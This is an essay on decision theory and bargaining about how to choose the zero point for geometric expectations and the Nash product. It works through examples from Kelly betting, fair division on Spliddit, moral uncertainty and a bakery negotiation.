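In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. Sen imagined a critic asking what the welfare numbers stand for if they don't come from lotteries, and being told that they come from introspection. Greaves thinks this is too permissive a test of whether a word has a definite meaning, though requiring a measurement procedure for every word would be too strict. She tentatively concludes that "wellbeing", as utilitarians used it before the 1940s, did not pick out one scale. She compares it to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. Everybody knows which is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which.

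The logarithmic rule handles this kind of vagueness unusually well. Suppose someone prefers bigger packages and must choose between a cube of side 3 and a coin toss between cubes of side 1 and side 4. The toss has the smaller average side (2.5 against 3) but the larger average volume (32.5 against 27). Its geometric expectation is smaller on both measures (2 against 3 for side, 8 against 27 for volume). The two measures must agree because ln(s³) is 3 ln s, and tripling every score doesn't change their order. In general, someone using the rule can replace a measure g with ag^p, for any positive a and p, without changing any choice, but replacing it with g + b can change choices. This isn't a problem for packages, because side, face and volume all reach zero at the same point.

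Wellbeing has no agreed zero point. According to Greaves, Sen's side claims that there are facts about the ratios of differences in each person's wellbeing, such as whether the step from one life to another is twice the step between two others. Those facts fix a scale only up to positive affine transformation, as lottery preferences do. So even if Sen is right that wellbeing exists independently of lotteries, a defender of the logarithmic rule would still have no zero point.

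One reader suggested starting from remarks like "I want x about twice as much as I want y". These make sense, but preferences between lotteries can't express them, because adding a constant to a utility function changes the ratio without changing the preferences. If such remarks are literally true, desire has a zero at indifference, but many outcomes would lie below it, as with a neutral level of wellbeing.

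Separating goodness from lottery utility also has a drawback. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by a given sum of individual utilities. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that any observer who meets those conditions must evaluate social states by a weighted version of the original sum.

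A small example shows why a logarithm doesn't fit. Suppose two people have goodness levels of 1 and 9 in one state, 9 and 1 in a second, and 4 each in a third. The sum ranks both unequal states above the equal one, by 10 to 8. If we valued each person's prospects by the expected logarithm of their goodness, Harsanyi's conditions would require the observer to rank states by a weighted sum of those logarithms. The first state would then beat the third only if the second person had more than 1.7 times the first person's weight, and the second state would beat the third only if the first person had more than 1.7 times the second's. No weights satisfy both conditions, so anyone who adds up goodness across people and accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to average it over lotteries in the ordinary way. Defenders of the logarithmic rule can avoid this conclusion by denying that goodness adds up across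 people. Many of them will be glad to do so, but that is a substantial moral commitment to make for the sake of an averaging method.

### One ranking of lotteries, many averages

The robot example is an instance of a general theorem. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, a post under a pseudonym, proves it for a large family of averages. Choose any continuous, strictly increasing function f. The f-expectation of a quantity V is

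M_f[V] = f⁻¹(E[f(V)])

which means applying f to every value, taking the ordinary average, and then undoing f. If f leaves its input alone, this is the ordinary expectation. If f is the logarithm, it is the geometric expectation, and if f(V) = −1/V, it is the harmonic expectation. An f-utility function is a V that ranks lotteries as the agent does and gives each lottery a value equal to the f-expectation over its outcomes.

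An agent obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when it has an f-utility function, whichever f we choose. If U is an ordinary utility function, then V = f⁻¹(U) is an f-utility function, because the f-expectation of V is f⁻¹(E[U]), which is V's value for the lottery. Conversely, if V is an f-utility function, then U = f(V) is an ordinary one. Both substitutions preserve the ranking because f and its inverse are increasing.

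Consider an agent facing a fair coin toss between a bad outcome and a good one, and a third outcome that it finds exactly as good as the toss. All three rows describe the same preferences:

| Average in use | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Outcome as good as the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Geometric | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmonic | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

The idea is older than modern expected utility theory. In *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, Muliere and Parmigiani (1993) trace such averages to work by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, which anticipated later theories of rational choice. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* contains the same formula and concludes that any utility index of a lottery is some average of this kind over its consequences.

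The theorem weakens the first step of the redundancy objection, because defining utility by its ordinary expectation is a convention, and a theorist could use its geometric expectation instead. Greaves notes that utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation only given the requirement that an expectation represents the ranking. But the theorem also supports the objection, because under the geometric convention every agent that obeys the axioms already maximises the expected logarithm of its utility, so telling it to do so gives no advice.

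The new convention doesn't require the agent to choose a zero either. With V = e^U, replacing U by aU + b replaces V by e^b × V^a. The agent may change the unit of V and raise it to a positive power, but cannot add a constant. V is positive for every outcome, and V = 0 would correspond to an outcome infinitely worse than any other. This zero comes from the exponential function and gives the agent no reason to treat any particular outcome as the zero point.

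### Why the Nash product escapes

Every f-expectation lies between the lowest and highest values in the lottery, so an agent with an f-utility function never prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. The Nash product can rank a lottery above all of its outcomes, so no choice of f can represent it.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband Boston, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a job offer that would take them both to California, which he would like best and she would like about as much as Boston. Suppose that, as gains for the wife and the husband in that order, Boston is worth 1 and 5, Atlanta 4 and 1, and California 1 and 10:

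| | Wife's expected gain | Husband's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the two | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

The toss scores 7.5, although its outcomes score 5 and 4. The couple also prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but plans on Atlanta as the fallback if California is possible. Garrabrant sees this as fair, because the husband already does so well in the worlds where the offer comes through.

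One reader thought the couple could still be an ordinary expected utility maximiser if we treated "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. But on the figures above, the couple switches its fallback from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of California passes 1 in 27, so the description of the outcome would have to include the odds of something that didn't happen. If we can divide outcomes that finely, almost any pattern of choice will count as expected utility maximisation.

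StrivingForLegibility shows that two layers of the same kind of average collapse into one, with the weights multiplied together. A geometric average over parties of geometric averages over outcomes is therefore a single geometric average, and an agent that maximises it obeys the axioms. If each party's V is e^U, the logarithm of this average is a weighted sum of the parties' ordinary utilities, which is the utilitarian rule and needs no zero points. The Nash product takes a geometric average over parties but an ordinary one over outcomes, so its layers cannot merge.

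The redundancy objection therefore does not apply to the Nash product. The wife and the husband each have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function in the strict sense, and only the couple's joint rule takes logarithms. Another reader, citing Harsanyi, preferred to call such a rule a collective procedure and to keep the word "preferences" for individuals. That terminology may be better, but the procedure still needs a zero point for each spouse's utility.

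### Quantities with their own zero

Most successful uses of logarithms and products apply them to quantities other than utility. *unpacking geometric rationality* compares one person paid in dollars with another paid in yen. We can maximise the product of their incomes without knowing the exchange rate, and zero dollars is the same amount of money as zero yen. With utilities, the zeros may differ, so one person's +5 could be another's −2. Garrabrant's sequence relies on "natural features" of the world such as money. For each of these, we can ask what fixes its zero and whether utility has anything similar.

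Wealth has a zero for Kelly's gambler, once it is clear which holdings count as capital, because the stakes come out of capital and the winnings go back into it. Capital compounds, and at zero the compounding stops for good. People have long argued about whether this makes the logarithm a matter of taste. In *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM insists, as Kelly did, that the rule is about repeated bets. Thorp likewise credits Kelly and Leo Breiman with the mathematical results that distinguish the logarithm from other utility functions as a guide to investment.

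Repeated betting doesn't by itself justify Kelly's stake. With tips that are right 60 per cent of the time at even odds, staking everything on each of ten bets multiplies expected capital by 6.2, while Kelly's stake of a fifth multiplies it by 1.5. Staking everything, however, leaves only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money at the end. A gambler who prefers Kelly's stake must therefore also care about typical growth, or value money roughly logarithmically.

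*Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* tries to extend the growth argument to utility. If a coin toss multiplies utility by 1.5 or by 0.6, the expected factor is 1.05, but over many repetitions utility shrinks by about 5 per cent a round. The argument needs to supply a zero point for utility but assumes one instead. If the agent starts at 10, the first toss leads to 15 or 6. If zero is instead set at an outcome 100 units worse, the same toss takes the agent from 110 to 115 or 106, and the typical factor is 1.004, so utility grows. Nothing about utility determines which calculation is right, because nobody stakes utility and reinvests the proceeds. As one reader pointed out, lotteries yield resources or states of the world, which are assigned utility only afterwards.

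Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened receives ln q. Probabilities have a fixed scale, with impossibility at 0 and certainty at 1. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must also add up to 1, and adding a constant to each would change that total.

The purpose of the score, which is to reward honest forecasts, also fixes its zero. If a forecaster thinks that rain has a 70 per cent chance, a report of exactly 70 per cent gives the highest expected score. If the score were ln(q + 0.1) instead, where q is the probability reported for the actual outcome, the best report would be 74 per cent. The unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is part of the design.

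Utility has no fixed total and no true value for a report to match, unless the utility is itself a probability. A reader of one of Garrabrant's posts imagined an agent with two parts, each looking for one piece of a two-piece puzzle and caring only about the chance of finding its own piece. The product of the two chances is the chance of finishing the puzzle, and its zero is as natural as the zero of probability, but only if the searches are independent. If a coin decides which piece the agent looks for, each chance is 1/2 and the product is 1/4, even though the agent never finds both pieces.

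*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) studies the division of indivisible goods such as furniture or jewellery. Since May 2016, the free website Spliddit has divided such goods by maximizing the product of the users' values for their shares. Each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods and values a share at the sum of its goods' points. Under the site's earlier method, three people who each put 200 points on each of five goods could end up with three, one and one. This puzzled a user who was dividing an inheritance among four brothers. The values add up to 1,000 points however these goods are split, but their product is 24 million for that split and 32 million for two, two and one, so maximizing the product selects the more even split.

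An empty share is worth zero because the points are additive. If a constant were added to the value of every share, two shares together would no longer be worth the sum of their separate values. Since no good has negative value, no share can be worth less than an empty one.

The method's fairness depends on this zero. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that maximizing the product always yields a division in which any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied share. Suppose two people divide four identical items worth 1 each. Maximizing the product gives them two apiece. If we add 10 to the first person's utility for every division, giving all four items to the second person scores 10 × 4 = 40, while an equal split scores 12 × 2 = 24. The first person would then get nothing and would envy the second even if one item were removed from the second's share.

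An empty share means that a brother gets nothing in the division, but it doesn't measure how well he is doing in life. If the brothers were dividing chores, an empty share would be the best one, not the worst. *unpacking geometric rationality* raises a related worry about agents who act over time. A quantity that can't be negative can still shrink, so changes in it may be negative. An agent that has already begun acting may also have no option that amounts to receiving nothing.

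### The remaining problem for one agent and for several

A single agent's settled preferences between lotteries do not determine a zero. An ordinary utility function describes those preferences, including the agent's caution. If the agent also has an independent measure of goodness and follows the logarithmic rule, an observer can work out its zero from its choices. Suppose the outcomes score 1, 4 and 9 on that measure, and the agent can exchange the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst. If it demands at least a 63 per cent chance of the best outcome, its zero is at 0 on the measure. If it demands 44 per cent, its zero is at −10, and if it demands 38 per cent, its zero is at −100. As the zero moves lower, the required chance falls towards 37.5 per cent, which is what an agent that maximises expected goodness would demand.

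The zero-point problem therefore remains for a single agent only if the agent measures goodness independently of its attitude to risk and has yet to decide what that attitude should be. For this agent, choosing a zero amounts to choosing how cautious to be at each level of goodness. Unless it has a reason to treat a particular outcome as zero, it has no more basis for choosing the zero than for choosing the degree of caution, and it could just as well choose the caution directly.

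When several parties use the Nash product, the problem remains even if all their preferences are settled and utility is defined as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it. The zeros here determine how the parties share the gains. If the wife's zero rises by half a unit, Atlanta beats Boston by 3.5 to 2.5 in a straight choice between the two cities, even though neither spouse's preferences have changed.

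## How moving the zero changes the recommendation

Shifting the wife's zero by half a unit changed the couple's choice between Boston and Atlanta, but a shift of the same size can make no difference in other cases. For a single agent, the effect depends on how far the zero is from the outcomes at stake. For several parties, it also depends on whose zero moves and in what proportion to the others.

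### From near-neutrality to a veto

Suppose a single agent's zero lies c units below the 0 on its scale, so that an outcome with utility u has a gain of u + c. Take a lottery with expected utility m and variance V, the average squared distance of its outcomes from m. The lottery's average lies D = m + c above the zero. An outcome that differs from the average by x has a gain of D + x, and if x is small compared with D,

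ln(D + x) = ln D + x/D − x²/(2D²) + …

Now average over the lottery's outcomes. The differences x average to nothing and their squares average to V, which leaves

ln D − V/(2D²) + …

Turning this back from a logarithm into a utility, the lottery is about as good as a certain utility of

m − V/(2D)

The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by twice the distance to the zero. As c grows, the penalty shrinks towards nothing and the ranking approaches that of an expected utility maximiser.

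Jean and Helms (1983), in *Geometric Mean Approximations*, trace the formula's use in finance to Henry Latané, who in 1959 proposed estimating a geometric mean from the ordinary mean and the variance. The penalty is an instance of the risk premium, the amount someone would give up to exchange a gamble for its average. Pratt (1964) discussed this premium for utility functions of money in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. For small risks, it is half the variance times a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1/D for a logarithm.

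The fair toss between utilities of 1 and 9, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, shows how good the approximation is and where it fails:

| Zero at | Approximate value of the toss | Sure utility exactly as good as the toss |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| −100 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| −10 | 4.47 | 4.46 |
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 3.00 | 1.27 |

The values in the last column fall from just under the toss's average of 5 towards its worst outcome of 1. Once the zero reaches 1, the veto applies and the toss is no better than that outcome. By placing the zero below 1, we can make the agent value this toss at anything between 1 and 5.

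However low the zero is set, the agent still disagrees with an expected utility maximiser about some choices. With the zero at −1,000, it still prefers a certain 4.995 to the toss. It also remains very cautious about lotteries whose outcomes lie hundreds of units apart, because its caution depends on how large the stakes are relative to the distance to the zero.

### The gamble with the Earth

The gamble with a 51 per cent chance of a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing this one comes from *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had just agreed emphatically that a follower of Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he was willing to play. Cowen also asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Cowen returned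 to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), when a judge cited Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip a coin for life on Earth.

Let this Earth be worth 1 unit more than extinction and a second Earth another unit, and put the zero c units below extinction. The gains are then c if the gamble fails, c + 1 if nobody plays and c + 2 if it succeeds. With a probability p of success, someone using the logarithmic rule accepts when

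p ln(c + 2) + (1 − p) ln c > ln(c + 1)

which, solved for p, becomes

p > ln((c + 1)/c) / ln((c + 2)/c)

| Distance of the zero below extinction, in Earths | Chance of success the agent demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 87.0% |
| 1 | 63.1% |
| 10 | 52.3% |
| 24 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 50.2% |

The variance formula gives nearly the same threshold with less work. The gamble has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, which is 0.02 more than staying put, and a variance of almost exactly 1. The agent accepts if the penalty 1/(2D) is below 0.02, so D must be above 25. Since D is c + 1.02, this happens once c passes about 24.

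Cowen's follow-up question separates low zeros from high ones more sharply. After one success there are two Earths to stake, and the possible gains are c, c + 2 and c + 4. These have the same ratios as the gains in the first bet would have if the zero were half as far below extinction. An agent that accepts only when its zero is more than 24 times as far below extinction as its current holdings are above extinction will eventually stop if it keeps winning. If its zero lies 100 Earths below extinction, it plays with one, two and four Earths, and stops if it reaches eight.

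The chance of getting that far is 0.51³, or about 13 per cent. This agent therefore accepts an 87 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of eight Earths, even though the main attraction of its rule was caution. An expected utility maximiser who values every Earth equally never stops, and after ten rounds there is a 0.1 per cent chance that anything is left. Lowering the zero removes the veto on extinction, but it also brings back much of the risk-taking that the veto was supposed to prevent.

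### Two parties and two options

With two parties, moving the zero changes how they share the gains. Suppose party 1 prefers one of two options, party 2 prefers the other, and they may also choose a lottery between them. Each party's utility is 1 for its favourite and 0 for the other option. A lottery that selects party 1's favourite with probability q gives the parties expected utilities of q and 1 − q, so the Pareto frontier is the straight line u₁ + u₂ = 1.

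Raising u₁ a little raises party 1's term in the logarithm of the Nash product at the rate w₁/(u₁ − d₁), and lowers party 2's term at the rate w₂/(u₂ − d₂). At the best point on the line the two rates are equal, so the gains are in the ratio of the weights. They add up to 1 − d₁ − d₂, and therefore

u₁ = d₁ + w₁(1 − d₁ − d₂)

Each party receives its zero plus a share, equal to its weight, of whatever is left over. The same formula, rearranged, is

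u₁ = w₁ + w₂d₁ − w₁d₂

Raising party 1's zero by one unit gives party 1 w₂ more, and raising party 2's zero by one unit gives it w₁ less. The smaller a party's weight, the more it gains from a higher zero of its own.

The couple's choice between Boston and Atlanta fits this pattern if they can draw lots. On the new scales the wife's zero is at −1/3 and the husband's is at −1/4, and with equal weights the best lottery gives Atlanta an 11/24 chance, or 46 per cent. If her zero rises by half of one of her original units, Atlanta's chance rises to 13/24, or 54 per cent. With lotteries, the recommendation therefore shifts gradually instead of switching abruptly from one city to the other, as it did in the straight choice.

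*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* states this kind of response as an axiom, disagreement point monotonicity, which requires a party's payoff to rise strictly whenever its own zero rises. On a straight frontier, the Nash solution satisfies the axiom until the chosen point reaches one end of the line. Where the frontier has a corner, as in the grants example below, a party's zero can rise somewhat without increasing its payoff.

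### When a one per cent theory decides

The formula can give a u₁ above 1 or below 0, which no lottery between the two options provides. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves cover this case in their Proposition 3, about an agent torn between two moral theories that disagree over two options. If the line through the two options is extended in both directions, until theory 1 is at its zero at one end and theory 2 is at its zero at the other, the formula gives the point on that line with the highest Nash product. The product rises steadily towards that point from either side. If the point lies between the two options, the agent chooses the corresponding lottery. If it lies beyond one of them, the agent chooses that option outright, since it is the nearest available.

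So a theory that the agent almost certainly rejects can sometimes get everything it wants. Call theory 1's favourite A and theory 2's favourite B, and ask when the agent should choose B for certain. Moving a small probability from B to A raises theory 1's logarithm in proportion to u₁(A) − u₁(B), divided by its gain from B, and lowers theory 2's logarithm correspondingly. The agent stays at B if the loss is at least as large as the improvement:

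w₂ × (u₂(B) − u₂(A)) / (u₂(B) − d₂) ≥ w₁ × (u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)

Except in the case of equality, this is the condition Cotton-Barratt and Greaves give. The right-hand side becomes small when theory 1's zero is far below B, however large w₁ is.

Suppose the agent has 99 per cent credence in theory 1 and 1 per cent in theory 2, and that each theory values its favourite option at 1 and the other at 0. If theory 2's zero is at 0 and theory 1's is at d₁, the chance of A, theory 1's favourite, is 0.99 + 0.01d₁. That chance is 99 per cent when d₁ is 0, 49 per cent when d₁ is −50, and 0 per cent when d₁ is −99 or below.

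With the zero at −99, theory 1 gains 100 from A and 99 from B, so choosing B reduces its gain by only 1%. Theory 2 gains 1 from B and nothing from A. A rule based only on proportions will treat the choice as nearly irrelevant to theory 1 and vital to theory 2, although the choice may be very important according to theory 1.

Raising theory 2's zero makes the result easier to reach. Theory 1's zero has to fall only to −49.5 if theory 2's is 0.5, and only to −9.9 if theory 2's is 0.9. With theory 2's zero at 0.9, the agent must give B at least a 90 per cent chance whatever theory 1's zero is, because otherwise theory 2 would end up below its zero.

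Cotton-Barratt and Greaves relate the condition to the fear of fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines decisions because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Their example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. If she maximises expected moral value, the number of insects can outweigh her doubts, so that she spends nearly all her time and money on them. Under the Nash product with two options, multiplying the number of insects changes the unit of the insect-friendly theory, which does not affect the recommendation provided that the theory's zero keeps the same relative position to the values of the two options.

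The choice of zeros can still let one theory dominate the decision. Suppose someone sets both zeros at the outcome of a war that devastates humanity and leaves insects as badly off as if Heiyau ignored them. On her human-centred theory, the zero is then vastly worse than either way of spending her money, while on the insect theory it is as good as spending nothing on insects. The insect theory wins outright, and the condition that makes it win includes nothing that would count as evidence for it. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves do not find this surprising, since the human-centred theory's low zero gives it a weak bargaining position, but they add that this will not reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. They leave open whether the condition holds in real cases, because that depends on how the agent identifies the zero.

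### Low zeros and hidden comparisons of units

Now let all the zeros recede together. Put party 1's zero at −ck₁, party 2's at −ck₂ and so on, where each k is a fixed positive rate, and let c grow. Party 1's term becomes

w₁ ln(u₁ + ck₁) = w₁ ln(ck₁) + (w₁/k₁)(u₁/c) − …

The constant at the start is the same for every option, and the omitted terms shrink at least as fast as 1/c². For large c, the order of the options is therefore the order of

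(w₁/k₁)u₁ + (w₂/k₂)u₂ + …

This is the utilitarian rule, which requires a common unit of utility. The rates of retreat provide that unit. Before weighting, k₁ units of party 1's utility count as much as k₂ units of party 2's.

The barter between Bill and Jack shows the effect. Lower both zeros by c units and compare Nash's solution, with gains of 12 and 5, with the trade in which Bill keeps the ball, with gains of 14 and 4:

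(12 + c)(5 + c) − (14 + c)(4 + c) = 4 − c

Once both zeros are lowered by the same amount, if it is more than four units, Bill keeps the ball, just as he did when we added up their gains. If Jack's zero is lowered only a tenth as far as Bill's, the difference is 4 + 0.8c and Nash's solution always has the larger product, just as it had the larger sum when Jack's utilities were ten times larger. Using very low zeros therefore doesn't avoid comparing Bill's units with Jack's, because choosing how far to lower each zero makes that comparison.

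Lowering the zeros tends to eliminate compromise. On the straight frontier, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and both zeros at −c, party 1's chance of getting its favourite is 0.6 + 0.2c, which rises from 60 per cent when c is 0 to certainty once c reaches 2. The lottery remains in place however far the zeros recede only if w₁/k₁ exactly equals w₂/k₂.

The constants that people add to keep scores above zero can also introduce a comparison between people's units of utility. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) studies a weighted Nash product with a smoothing parameter ω, between 0 and 1. Each person starts with extra utility equal to ω times the value of their favourite item, so that item determines how far their zero moves. If ω could grow without limit, the rule would end up adding people's utilities, with each person's favourite item counted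 as 1. On that scale, someone who likes ten items equally can reach a total of 10, while someone who wants only one item can never exceed 1. The comparison is weaker at the small values of ω that the paper allows, but it is still present.

### Zeros that make no difference

Two people can disagree about the zeros and still agree about the solution. de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, uses a lemma of Harsanyi's to show when. Let s be an available option with utilities s₁, s₂, …, and let d₁, d₂, … be the parties' zeros. With equal weights, s is the Nash solution exactly when there are positive multipliers λ₁, λ₂, …, one for each party, such that s maximizes the sum λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … over the available options and the rescaled gains λ₁(s₁ − d₁), λ₂(s₂ − d₂), … are all equal. With unequal weights, the rescaled gains must be proportional to the weights instead.

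Where the frontier is smooth, its slope at s fixes the multipliers apart from a common factor. The second condition then gives every disagreement point that leads to s:

d₁ = s₁ − t(w₁/λ₁), d₂ = s₂ − t(w₂/λ₂), …

for any positive t. These points form a ray that starts at the solution and runs away from the frontier.

For example, let the frontier be the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1 with both utilities positive, and let the parties have equal weights. At the point (0.6, 0.8) the multipliers are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, so along the ray party 2's zero falls by 0.75 for every unit that party 1's falls. The disagreement points (0.4, 0.65), (−0.2, 0.2) and (−1, −0.4) lie on this ray, and all give the solution (0.6, 0.8). Moving only party 1's zero, even by a tiny amount, takes us off the ray and changes the solution.

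Part of this result has served as an axiom. Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, require that the solution stay the same if we replace the disagreement point with a mixture of itself and the solution. One motivation is that if the parties reach an agreement while a breakdown might still lead to the same outcome, learning whether it would should not make them reopen the agreement. De Clippel calls the axiom Disagreement Point Convexity and shows that it does much to single out the Nash solution.

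The ray also explains the limit for low zeros. Along it, each party's zero falls at the rate k = w/λ. The limiting weighted sum therefore has weights w/k = λ, and s already maximises that sum.

Lines of many different slopes can touch the frontier at a corner without crossing it, so a wedge of disagreement points gives the same solution. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe three options with values of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories. With both zeros at 0, the agent chooses the middle option for any credence in theory 1 between 0.3 and 0.7. If theory 1's zero moves down to −1, the range becomes 0.51 to 0.85. An agent with equal credences then switches from the middle option to a lottery that gives theory 2's favourite a small chance and otherwise selects the middle option.

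### The grants example

A larger case from Cotton-Barratt and Greaves lets us map every possible pair of zeros. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. The first, a1, is for cash transfers to poor communities, and a2 is for leaflets promoting veganism. The third, a3, is for a local attempt to eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and a4 is for migraine research in which researchers inject rats with one randomly chosen chemical after another. Abdullah is torn between two versions of utilitarianism. On theory 1 all sentient creatures count, including rats, and on theory 2 only humans do.

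| Application | Theory 1 (all species) | Theory 2 (humans only) |
|---|---|---|
| a1: cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| a2: vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| a3: disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| a4: migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

If the two theories have equal credence and lotteries are allowed, the Pareto frontier consists of two line segments, one from a1 to a3 and the other from a3 to a2. Theory 1 gains 5 units for each unit that theory 2 loses along the first segment, and 5 units for every 9 along the second.

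At each end of each stretch, we can check whether a small step along it raises the product. A step away from a1 towards a3 changes the sum of logarithms in proportion to

5/(10 − d₁) − 1/(10 − d₂)

Abdullah stays at a1 if this is zero or negative, which means that d₁ is at most 5d₂ − 40. The same test at a3, with gains of 15 − d₁ and 9 − d₂, shows that he goes all the way to a3 once d₁ is at least 5d₂ − 30. A step from a3 towards a2 has the effect

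5/(15 − d₁) − 9/(9 − d₂)

which is positive only if d₁ is above 10 + 5d₂/9. Repeating the test at a2 gives the last boundary. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves provide the values but no such map; the one below is a new calculation from their table, with equal credences added.

| Theory 1's zero, d₁ | Abdullah's choice |
|---|---|
| At most 5d₂ − 40 | a1 |
| Between 5d₂ − 40 and 5d₂ − 30 | Lottery: a3 with chance (d₁ − 5d₂ + 40)/10, otherwise a1 |
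| From 5d₂ − 30 to 10 + 5d₂/9 | a3 |
| Above 10 + 5d₂/9 | Lottery: a2 with chance (d₁ − 10 − 5d₂/9)/10, otherwise a3 |
| At least 20 + 5d₂/9, with d₂ below 0 | a2 |

The map applies wherever some option or lottery leaves both theories above their zeros. We can check it at zeros of −35 and 0, where it gives an even lottery between a1 and a3. The lottery's expected gains are 47.5 and 9.5, and their product is 451.25, which is higher than the 450 that a1 and a3 each score on their own.

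If theory 2's zero is at 0, theory 1's zero can lie anywhere from −30 to 10 without changing the choice of a3. This 40-unit range is four times the distance between theory 1's best and worst options on the frontier, so Abdullah could be very unsure of theory 1's zero and still know to choose a3. If theory 2's zero is at 8, the range shrinks to 4.4 units, from 10 to about 14.4.

The pairs of zeros that lead to a3 form a wedge with its point at a3, so the margin for error is narrow when both zeros are near the options and widens as they move away. When both zeros are far below the options, the choice depends only on how fast one falls relative to the other. Abdullah chooses a3 if theory 1's zero falls between 5/9 and 5 times as fast as theory 2's. If it falls faster than that, the choice is a1, theory 2's favourite, and if it falls more slowly, the choice is a2, theory 1's favourite.

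The rat experiments don't appear on the map because a2 is better on theory 1 and no worse on theory 2. They can still affect the decision if Abdullah uses their value of −50 to set theory 1's zero.

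## The status quo or doing nothing as the zero

It seems more natural to set the zero at what happens if the parties agree on nothing than at an option they have already rejected. Nash did this in his barter example, where Bill and Jack keep their own things if they don't trade. In most other cases, "the status quo" could mean several things, and each may lead to a different agreement.

Suppose that Ann and Ben own a bakery and are discussing an expansion that would bring them 120 to divide each year, in thousands of dollars. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their utilities be proportional to money and their weights equal. At present Ann takes home 50 and Ben 40. If neither of them does anything, the lease runs out, the bakery closes, and Ben gets back a deposit worth 10. If each did as well as possible alone, Ann would earn 60 at a hotel and Ben 30 at a market stall. If their talks broke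 down in anger, they would go to court, which would leave Ann with 40 and Ben with nothing. In each case the Nash solution gives them their zeros plus half of whatever remains:

| Zero | Ann's zero | Ben's zero | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present state continues | 50 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| Nobody does anything | 0 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Each does their best alone | 60 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
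| The talks break down | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Ann and Ben could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about the division, because each could measure gains from a different row. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, let the final allocation depend on both the status quo and the threat point. They also dropped Nash's symmetry condition and arrived at a class of solutions instead of a single formula.

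### A default world

Garrabrant's early suggestion was to count from a default world that is achievable, so that everyone can be at or above zero together.

Zeros can conflict if they are not achievable together. Suppose the hotel would pay either Ann or Ben 70 but has only one vacancy. If each person's zero is the 70 they would earn in that job, the zeros add up to 140, and no division of 120 can give both people that much. Zeros taken from a single achievable world cannot conflict in this way, because that world leaves everyone exactly at zero.

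If some option also puts everyone above zero, Garrabrant can show that utilitarians and egalitarians agree on the Nash solution when we choose units so that each person gains 1 from it. In these units, the Nash solution has the largest sum of gains, which utilitarians want, and the largest minimum gain, which egalitarians want. In the barter, Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 both become 1. The trade in which Bill keeps the ball gives them 1.17 and 0.8, so both its sum and its minimum are lower. But the two views agree only relative to the default world, since a different zero can lead to a different solution and different units.

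Requiring the zero point to be achievable barely narrows the choice, because every available option and lottery qualifies. Garrabrant suggested that understanding boundaries might help. Critch (2022) had developed this idea a few months earlier in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, which defines a boundary as whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border.

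Critch observes that what happens to people after they leave a negotiation can depend on how they behaved in it. Someone who receives a threat during business talks may call the police instead of just going home. A fallback therefore counts as fixed only if something protects it. For many people the fallback is their home, which has walls and which others usually leave alone. To find the disagreement point, Critch would ask whether a strong physical boundary already separates the parties. If not, the next question is whether a social convention protects each of them, and failing that, whether they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which party they would be.

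The proposal works well for neighbours with houses to return to. It is less useful when the boundary itself is in dispute, as in Critch's example of a war between states over where their border will run. Asking what people would have agreed to without knowing who they were may also be circular, because on Garrabrant's account people in that position would maximise the Nash product, which already requires a zero.

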